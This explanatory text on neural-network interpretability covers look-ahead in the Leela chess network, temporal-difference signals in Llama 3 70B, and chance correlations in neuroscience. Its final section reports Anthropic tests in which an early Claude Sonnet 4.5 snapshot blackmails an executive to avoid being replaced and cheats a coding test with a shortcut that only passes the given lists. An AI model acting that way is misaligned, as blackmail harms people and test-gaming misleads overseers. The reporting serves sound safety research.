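Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program. It normally combines a neural network with a search algorithm that tries out moves and replies. To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search and play whichever move the network's policy ranks highest. Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs.

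Leela picks a move in a single pass. It has no waiting time in which to improve its plan, as the Sokoban network did when the agent stood still, so its trace runs over layers and board squares instead of time steps. The network has 15 layers, numbered from 0, and after each one it holds 768 numbers for every square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for how much each square takes in from each square on the board. A feed-forward step then updates each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores a move from the numbers on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

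The order of the layers limits which states can affect which, as time did in the earlier examples. A state in layer 10 can affect layer 12, but not the other way round.

### Puzzles that seem to need look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela considers its own later moves when it chooses the next one. They say a network looks ahead if it represents future moves along a line of play and these representations affect its current choice. It doesn't have to compare several lines, which they would call search.

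Each player's move is counted separately, so the 1st move is Leela's, the 2nd is the opponent's reply and the 3rd is Leela's follow-up. In one puzzle from the paper, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving away the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, to remove positions that simple rules of thumb can solve. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if Leela missed the solution, they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

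Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" position. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept variants in which Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10% while the small network's output hardly changed, then chose the one that changed the small network's output least. The two positions therefore differ in a detail that affects Leela's output but that a weak player would mostly overlook.

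### The square of the third move

In each test, the experimenters patched a single square after a single layer and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. They had picked corruptions that change Leela's choice, so they were bound to see a drop somewhere, and the evidence lies in where it occurred.

In early layers, the corrupted square mattered most, because at first the two runs differ only there. In the last layers, the 1st move's target square mattered most, because the network reads the move's score there. In between, the 3rd move's target square had a large effect. Patching it after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Even the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares, picked separately for each puzzle, averaged only 0.55.

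They next investigated how this information reaches the first move. When they patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. It often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing the attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in just over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

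Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the 3rd move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads moved out of its target square and left the rest of the network unchanged. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

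The researchers also trained a probe that starts from the 1st move's target square and predicts the 3rd move. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same probe trained on a network with random weights. The gap shows that the probe's accuracy comes partly from what Leela learned, but Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the probe alone would not support claims about the mechanism. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt Leela's play, but so did random changes. In Sokoban, overwriting the arrows made the agent switch to a different plan, but the team had no edit that did this to Leela.

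Several results remained unexplained. The target square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, although a player who looks ahead has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Alternatively, removing the opponent's best reply may not make Leela's own move look any worse. The researchers also couldn't explain why target squares matter so much more than the squares the pieces come from. Jenner told Filan that the interventions had no effect in some puzzles.

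### Further ahead, in some kinds of puzzle

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square that Leela has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the Lichess puzzles before filtering. Jenner and colleagues noticed that the effects they measured were weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others.

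*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up by sorting puzzles by which moves share a target square. In type 112, the first two moves go to one square and the third goes to another. In type 123, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head for type 112 but mattered less for the other types, and no single head stood out for type 123. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, whereas another head, L12H17, mattered more when it didn't.

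Cruz then looked for later moves. In puzzles of type 11223, where Leela gives up a piece twice on different squares, patching the 5th move's target square had a strong effect. In type 11233, where the 5th move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, patching it had hardly any effect. The 7th move seems to be near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe predicted the move only slightly better from Leela than from a random network.

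Probes could decode the opponent's moves quite well, even though patching the squares for those moves had little effect. The network may represent these moves without using them, like unit c in the invented example. It could also spread the information over several squares, in which case patching one square at a time would miss it.

The dependence on puzzle type makes it harder to say what kind of mechanism this is. A sceptic can argue that Leela has memorised many patterns that each span several moves, such as "give up the knight here if the rook can reach that file". Such a pattern would also make the rook's square important. Specialised heads for different puzzle types fit this view well. But L12H12 responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they occur at moves 1 to 3 or two moves later, so at least part of the mechanism is reusable. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle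 whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

They also leave open whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions in which Leela had no clear preference between two lines, and found about 600 that met all the conditions. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. But the probabilities of all moves have to add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. The result would be the same if Leela looked ahead along each line separately and combined them only in the final ranking.

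Jenner described a more telling test to Filan. In positions with two ways to start a checkmate, disrupting either one alone left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered it. The team tried this on only a few puzzles and never published it.

### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not have seen cases where look-ahead finds the right move but the network plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They first reported vanishing solutions in August 2025, when the paper was titled *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and added their explanation in a later revision.

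The study used the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The method removes everything the later layers would add and passes the rest through the normal output stage. These early readouts play recognisable chess and improve with depth. In a tournament between them, the readout after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, earned a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

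Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks top at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They applied nearly the same filters as the 2024 study and also required Leela to give each of its later correct moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

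Look-ahead may fail in these puzzles, and an early layer may rank the correct move first by luck. The definition makes luck a real worry, because the correct move could briefly rank first at any of many layers. Or look-ahead may work and something later may override it. In that case, the 3rd move should leave the same traces inside the network as in solved puzzles.

The network still looked ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles. The 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching that square had more effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

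But look-ahead could be present without having produced the early solution. To test whether it had, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They cut the connection from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, then checked whether the correct move no longer ranked first in the layer-13 readout.

| What the experimenters cut | Puzzles in which the correct move lost the top place |
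|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in both heads | 7.5% |

So luck can't explain all of the early solutions, because a measured 44.4% of them depended on information about the 3rd move. The true share is probably higher, since that information can also travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, nobody has shown that the early solution needed look-ahead. The paper's conclusion that Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is well supported for some forgotten puzzles and plausible for many others.

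### What overrides them

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have acted, so it drops from first place in the final feed-forward step.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed hand-written scores for things like king safety and threats from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. For a score c and a layer ℓ, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change that score:

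Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the readout at layer ℓ assigns to move m. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, earlier layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers steered the network. They found the direction in the activations that makes the final policy give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it on every square after layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Subtracting random directions did much worse. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, the same edit recovered 71.7%.

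With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so steering must do more than undo an override. It may make Leela favor forcing moves, which would help in most of these puzzles, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for part of the effect. Steering tended to work better with scores that tracked such moves more closely, but the score for the opponent's threats worked better than that relation predicted.

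Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the readouts hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. The early edit seems to have worked mainly by weakening what the final layer does, which makes the evidence for a late override fairly strong. "Safety" is a reasonable but less precise name for the override's cause, and nobody has traced the override to particular weights.

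The training objective does not explain why the network fails to play the solution in the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the solution.

### From selected positions to behaviour in general

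In the puzzles Leela solves, the layer-13 readout ranks the correct move first only 76.7% of the time, and the last layer corrects the rest. The late change that makes Leela fail the forgotten puzzles also makes it a much stronger player overall, so whether the change looks harmful or helpful depends on which puzzles a researcher collects.

The same applies to look-ahead. Each selection rule had a good reason, but each also removed the positions that would test a more general claim.

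| Rule for keeping a puzzle | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A small network misses the solution | Positions that rules of thumb can handle, where look-ahead may play no part |
| The opponent has one obvious reply | Positions in which Leela would have to weigh several replies |
| Leela finds the solution (the 2024 study) | Positions in which look-ahead finds the right move and something overrides it |
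| An earlier layer has the solution on top and the final output does not | Positions in which the last layer corrects an earlier mistake |

Jenner and colleagues set their thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning the thresholds to their experimental results. That protects against picking only the puzzles that give the desired answer, but it doesn't make the puzzles typical of chess. They do not claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position.

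The experiments show that the network contains a mechanism that carries information about future moves, and that this mechanism affects the network's choice in many hard tactical puzzles. They don't show how often the mechanism decides the move in an ordinary game. In the forgotten puzzles, a researcher could identify the mechanism correctly, confirm that it was active, and still predict the wrong move, because a correct prediction also requires knowing what else feeds into the output and how strongly.

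Whether Leela plays the correct first move also depends on the search that surrounds the network. With the search switched back on, Leela plays that move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine 800.

To find out how often look-ahead decides Leela's moves, researchers would have to intervene on a random sample of positions from ordinary games. That is harder than working with puzzles, because most positions have several good moves and replies, so nobody knows in advance which future square to patch.

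## Reward-prediction errors in a language model that learns by trial and error

The Sokoban and chess networks learned their games during training. A language model can also learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt records earlier choices and the points they earned, the model often chooses better next time. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model does this by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way for programs to learn from reward. They compared its activations, choice by choice, with the numbers a mathematical model of a learner would compute. Then they edited the activations that matched best.

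### Learning from prediction errors

A TD learner keeps an estimate V of each state's value, meaning the total reward to expect from that state onwards. After every step it computes an error:

error = reward + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to V(current state), so the estimate rises when the outcome is better than predicted and falls when it is worse.

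In an example two-step game, the first move leads from the start to a state called "orange" and earns nothing. The second move earns 6 points and ends the game. All values begin at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Episode | Error on reaching orange | Error on getting the points | V(start) afterwards | V(orange) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 6 + 0 − 0 = 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
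| 3 | 0 + 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | 6 + 0 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 3 | 5.25 |

In episode 2, the first move earns no points but produces an error of 3, because it brings the learner to a state that it now values. If the second move stopped earning points in episode 4, its error would be −5.25.

Demircan and colleagues used a variant called Q-learning, which stores a value Q for each action in each state. Its error is reward + γ · (the highest Q in the next state) − Q(the action just taken). Neuroscientists have linked errors of this kind to dopamine in several species, which is one reason to look for them in a network that wasn't designed to compute them.

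### Three tasks in a prompt

The model was Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. In each episode of the main task, it picked Left or Right, saw an apple or an orange, and then picked Left or Right again. Only the second choice earned points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with every earlier episode of the run in its prompt. The experimenters made the choices at random in the first 7 episodes so that Llama would see a range of outcomes. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best pair of moves, while the 8B version stayed roughly at chance.

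The researchers then fitted three simple learners to Llama's choices. They scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the learner assigns higher probability to the choices Llama made.

| Fitted learner | What it learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Immediate and later rewards | 2729 |
| Myopic learner (γ = 0) | Immediate rewards only | 2864 |
| Repetition | How often it took each action before, whatever the points | 5745 (worse than chance) |

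Neither first move earns an immediate reward, so the myopic learner can never prefer one to the other. Its deficit of 135 amounts to only 2% or 3% less probability per choice, but over several thousand choices that is strong evidence that Llama took later rewards into account.

The evidence for Q-learning in particular is weaker. The rewards were fixed in this version of the task and the prompt contained the whole history, so Llama could have looked up the episode with the highest reward so far and copied its moves, which none of the three fitted learners does.

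In the second task, Llama predicted other agents' next moves instead of choosing its own. The researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk to a goal on a 5×5 grid and gave Llama a log of each agent's moves and rewards. Llama's predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards in the log with random ones and left the moves unchanged, so it was using the rewards.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a hidden network of 15 words, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next word. TD learning applies here too if it predicts how often each word will soon appear instead of how much reward will come.

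### Matching features to errors, then removing them

To search for the errors, Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers, using activations recorded just before each choice. They also added two variants of the main task, one in which the rewards changed halfway through a run and one in which the results of the first move changed. Such changes produce large errors, which should make a feature that tracks the errors easier to find.

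They then correlated every feature with the errors of the fitted Q-learner. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so the errors account for about a third of that feature's variation. In the plotted examples, the feature jumps when the rewards or transitions change, as the errors do. Other features tracked the Q-values.

The match depends on some choices by the researchers. They averaged each error over the last four transitions, partly because this fit the activations well. They also picked the best of many candidate features. A few dozen were active in a typical layer, and perhaps a few thousand across the network.

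Next they removed the feature. Before each choice, they set it to zero in the autoencoder and replaced the layer 34 activations with the resulting reconstruction. Llama scored significantly fewer points, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. As a control, they zeroed the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the errors, and this did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. The control matters because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, and both edits introduced that imperfection. But a feature that barely correlates with the errors may also barely vary in this task, so removing it would change little. Zeroing an equally active feature unrelated to reward would have been a harder test.

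Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also substantially lowered the best correlations with both Q-values and errors in later layers. The only comparison was with the unedited network, so a different edit of the same size might have done similar damage. And because Llama was playing live, some of the drop could have come from the different text that its worse choices produced.

The grid task avoids this last problem because the log was the same with and without the edit. The researchers zeroed four features, each in a different layer and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the errors. Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agent's moves, while zeroing weakly correlated features in the same layers made very little difference. This is the cleanest of the interventions, though it tests Llama's predictions of another learner's behaviour rather than Llama's own choices.

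In the word task, zeroing one feature in layer 64 lowered the share of correct predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%, where a perfect predictor would get 25%. The researchers report no control feature here, and the imperfect reconstruction may account for some of the drop. The edit also distorted the clusters in the next layer's activations. The correlation with TD errors recovered quickly in later layers, so the network must have held the same information elsewhere or recomputed it.

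### When two slow series match by chance

A trace can correlate with a learner's variables by chance, a problem neuroscientists know well. A learner's values drift over a session, as do many signals in a brain or a network, and two unrelated series that both drift will often correlate. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

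The usual significance test assumes that every trial is a fresh piece of evidence. If a signal hardly changes from one trial to the next, most trials only repeat the last one. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives a simple correction for unrelated series in which each value depends directly only on the one before:

effective number of trials = N · (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

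Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the lag-one autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each value in a series correlates with the previous one. If both are 0.95, their product is 0.9025, and 200 trials are equivalent to 200 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 10, independent trials. The correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level then rises from 0.14 to about 0.63.

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that this problem had misled a line of research. Several prominent studies had reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn from reward, represent action values (the reward an animal expects from a particular action). To check the method, they simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and compared them with action values from an unrelated simulated learner. The standard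 test labelled 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also labelled 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so it could not distinguish the two kinds.

Real neurons gave similar results. The researchers tested recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats against the same unrelated values. The test labelled 36% of the monkey neurons and 23% of the rat neurons as action-value neurons. Longer sessions don't help, and can even increase the share of false positives, because the test then underestimates the size of chance correlations.

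To address this, they compared each neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions. A neuron that tracks the animal's values should match the values from its own session better than those from a different day. When they applied this test to recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. Chance alone would give about 2%. The stricter test also misses more true action-value neurons. It detected only 29% of the simulated ones, so some of the recorded neurons it rejected may have encoded action values.

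Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats with four tests that allow for drift. In three of the tests, they found significant numbers of action-value neurons in every region except the outer part of the striatum. In the fourth, the comparison with other sessions, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including the striatum.

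Shin and colleagues think this comparison can be too strict. In their experiments, the better side always switched at the start of a new block of trials, and blocks had similar lengths, so one session's values resembled another's or their mirror image. Even a real action-value neuron would therefore match many of the wrong sessions. They also simulated neurons with about as much drift as their recordings, and the standard test labelled just over 10% of them as action-value neurons instead of the expected 5%. This is much lower than 42%, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on how much the signals drift.

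The reply makes it hard to argue that these signals are only an artefact of drift. The older percentages still look too high, though, because every stricter test lowered them.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had a second objection, which better statistics for drift cannot answer. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing values. A Q-learning model still fitted its behaviour, and 38% of the neurons that encoded its choice probabilities passed the standard test for action-value neurons. Choice probabilities and action values move together, so a neuron that tracks one will correlate with the other. Shin and colleagues found that many neurons in their data carried a mixture of such quantities.

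### What the Llama study ruled out

TD errors vary more from step to step than values do, and Llama's runs included thousands of choices, so luck is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.58. But the averaging makes the series smoother. Taking a moving average of four unrelated numbers at a time gives neighbouring averages a correlation of 0.75. In the other two tasks, the researchers averaged over the entire history.

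A trend common to all the runs is a bigger worry. As a learner improves, its errors shrink while the prompt gets longer. A feature that only fades as the prompt grows would therefore correlate with the errors in every run, and collecting more runs wouldn't reveal that it tracks prompt length instead. The variants with a change halfway through help, because a steady fade would not produce a jump at the change.

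Smoothness could also affect the comparison between rival explanations. In the word task, the best features had an average correlation of 0.60 with TD errors but only 0.18 with a "surprise" signal from a learner that counts which word follows which. The researchers averaged the TD errors over the whole history but don't describe doing the same for surprise, so part of the gap may arise because a smoother series is easier to match.

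There are three main remedies for false matches, and Demircan and colleagues relied mostly on the last.

| Remedy | How it works | Use in the Llama study |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from other episodes | The feature should match the errors of its own run better than those of other runs | Not reported; in the grid task, they compared against a learner trained on random rewards |
| Randomised task variables | The experimenter varies something at random, so that it has no drift or trend to share | In part: random rewards in a second grid prompt, and random words in the word task |
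| Interventions | Changing the feature should change behaviour in the way the hypothesis predicts | Yes, with control features in two of the three tasks |

Anyone studying a language model can easily apply the first two remedies, because they can generate as many extra runs as they need. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several tests on simulated drifting signals. One of the best was a "pseudosession" test, which requires that the experimenter generated one of the two signals at random. It compares how well the other signal matches that random signal with how well it matches many other sequences that the same random process could have produced.

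This is harder in an agent's episode because what the agent sees depends on its earlier actions, and swapping in a different sequence would break that link. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for this situation, in which the analyst accounts for the earlier actions when redrawing the random variables.

An intervention tests for coincidence more directly. If the TD feature correlated with the errors only by chance, removing it should not hurt Llama's performance more than removing the control feature. But removal doesn't show that the feature is an error signal. A feature that records the latest reward, or marks that something unexpected happened, would also correlate with TD errors, and Llama would also do worse without it.

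These experiments did not test a more specific prediction of the TD formula. If an experimenter raises the error signal just after Llama picks Left, Left should gain value, and Llama should pick it more often in later episodes. Lowering the signal should have the opposite effect. The arrow edits in the Sokoban network were a test of this kind. For Llama, the evidence shows that some features that track TD errors contribute to learning from the prompt. How the network computes them is also unknown, as Demircan and colleagues acknowledge.

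### Later work on learning within a prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out TD learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) showed how in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out their construction in detail. With the right weights, each layer performs one round of TD updates on all the transitions in the prompt. The network would then compute new errors at each layer within a single pass, whereas Demircan and colleagues looked for one error per choice. A network could therefore use TD learning and leave a different trace from the one they looked for.

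A trained network may also use a method other than value-based learning. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small three-layer transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar grids and branching mazes from a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, a probe could accurately read the value of the current state, which would fit value-based learning, but it did even better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves available. Further tests suggested that the network computes its location and the direction to the goal, then moves that way. In the mazes, probes could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

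Instead, the maze network seems to mark the steps on the route to the reward while it reads the record, then look up the mark when it chooses. The network chose just as well when the researchers limited its last layer to records involving the current position, but worse when they also excluded the records on the route. This network is tiny and its training was specialised, so it may not resemble Llama. But it shows that a value can be easy to decode because it correlates with something simpler, which is also the problem with choice probabilities in the striatum.

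Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors inside a model's written reasoning. They had models solve maths problems and estimated the chance of success after each paragraph by having the model finish the solution many times from that point. They used the change in that chance from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. This measures the error directly, without fitting a learner to the model's behaviour. Under 1% of the activations in a layer were enough to predict this error. They call these activations "dopamine neurons", and they call a similar set that predicts the chance of success "value neurons".

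Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%, and zeroing the neurons ranked highest by a standard measure of importance left it at 65.8%. Removing the value neurons in one of these layers hardly affected the model's recall of facts. They describe this as preliminary causal evidence, partly because some of the chosen neurons may just have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could be destructive whatever they encode. The results also concern progress through a single solution, so they don't show that a model learns from one trial to the next in this way.

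Fitted learners like the ones in the Llama study don't account for the meaning of words. A Q-learner treats the names of its options as arbitrary labels, but *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that these names bias how language models explore. Some of what looks like a learned value could therefore be a preference the model had before the task began.

Even when a model holds information about values, editing that information may not change its action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. Each prompt showed only the current grid, so the model could not learn from earlier trials. After the model had reasoned, probes still correctly identified whether it held the key in 89.5% of unfamiliar states. Values inferred from its activations and choices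 predicted 45.2% of its actions in new cases, against 25% for guessing among four moves. Yet editing its activations during reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over its actions. When they transplanted the written reasoning from another decision, the model's action followed that text.

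## The "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during blackmail and cheating tests

Unlike prediction error, desperation has no formula from which researchers can calculate what its trace should look like at every step. To test whether something like desperation makes a language model misbehave, they must first decide what would count as desperation in the model's activations.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, including "desperate", "calm" and "angry". Adding some of these directions to its activations made the model blackmail or cheat more often in tests. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal concepts of emotions lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those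 emotions would, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

### Building and checking the directions

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they subtracted what the emotions had in common:

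v(desperate) = average over the "desperate" stories − average over all the emotions

Things unrelated to emotion still affected the readings. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. They found the directions in which these activations varied most, taking enough to account for half of the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. This made the traces less noisy and did not change the main findings.

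The researchers obtained a trace by projecting the activations at each token onto an emotion's direction, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In large collections of ordinary documents, each direction was most active on passages that illustrate its emotion. The "desperate" direction makes the model more likely to write words like "urgent" and "bankrupt". The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, and the matching directions became active on them. One prompt came from a user with no job, no savings and an eviction notice.

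Vocabulary alone could explain much of this, because stories about desperate people share many words even when "desperate" isn't one of them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near each word. A word's vector is the same in every sentence. On stories from a replication that used Anthropic's prompt, averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41% and 51% of the time on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing.

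The dose test is harder to explain this way. A user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose goes from safe to life-threatening, "afraid" rises and "calm" falls. In another version, the user feels great and wants more. Early layers respond about equally to 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in later layers "terrified" is much higher for the larger dose. The model has evidently combined the number with what it means for the user, which averaged word vectors can't do.

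The dose plots cover "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm", but not "desperate". They show that the method can produce a direction that responds to meaning, so the "desperate" direction probably does too.

In an early steering test, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating also used for chess players. They then added emotion directions while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 directions, the effect of adding a direction closely followed how well its natural activity had predicted the model's preferences (r = 0.85). General disruption would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so here the natural activity and the steering results support each other.

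### The trace in two episodes

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the summary Anthropic published alongside the paper, tracks the "desperate" direction in two tests. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The experimenters used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

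The direction first becomes active while the model reads other people's emails, including one where the officer begs a colleague to keep quiet. It becomes active again when the model writes as Alex. Its activation peaks as the model reasons that "only 7 minutes remain" and decides on blackmail, then returns to normal when the model goes back to routine emails.

In the second test, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can. The "desperate" direction is low during the first attempt, rises after each failure and peaks when the model considers cheating. The model has noticed that all the test lists share a mathematical property, which allows a shortcut that doesn't work for other lists. The direction subsides once the shortcut passes the tests.

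In both episodes the direction rises before the act, as it would have to if it caused the act. But a direction that tracked the number of failures, the lack of good options or the approaching decision to cheat would have risen and fallen at much the same points.

### Whose desperation?

In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction first rises at the officer's email, before Alex has done anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions typically represent whichever emotion matters for the current passage or the one about to come. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own role at the end.

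The team tested this with eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. Readings just before the reply predicted those during it (r = 0.87) much better than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). So the model switches from the user's emotion to the one its reply calls for, often within a few tokens.

Although the directions are "local," they respond to more than the latest word. In one pair of prompts, a user says that a marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" direction's activation still differs somewhat between the two prompts throughout the shared text. The model can also use its earlier activations when needed, so it can track a character's emotion without keeping any one direction active.

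These findings limit what an analyst can infer about the agent from a trace. Anthropic suggests using spikes in desperation as an early warning of misbehaviour, but a simple alarm would also go off while the model reads a desperate email. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that Sonnet 4.5 represents the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's separately, although the directions for the present speaker overlap with those derived from stories. An analyst who has only the story-based trace therefore needs to check whose words the model is processing. A fall in the trace doesn't show that the pressure is gone, because everything that produced the pressure is still in the context.

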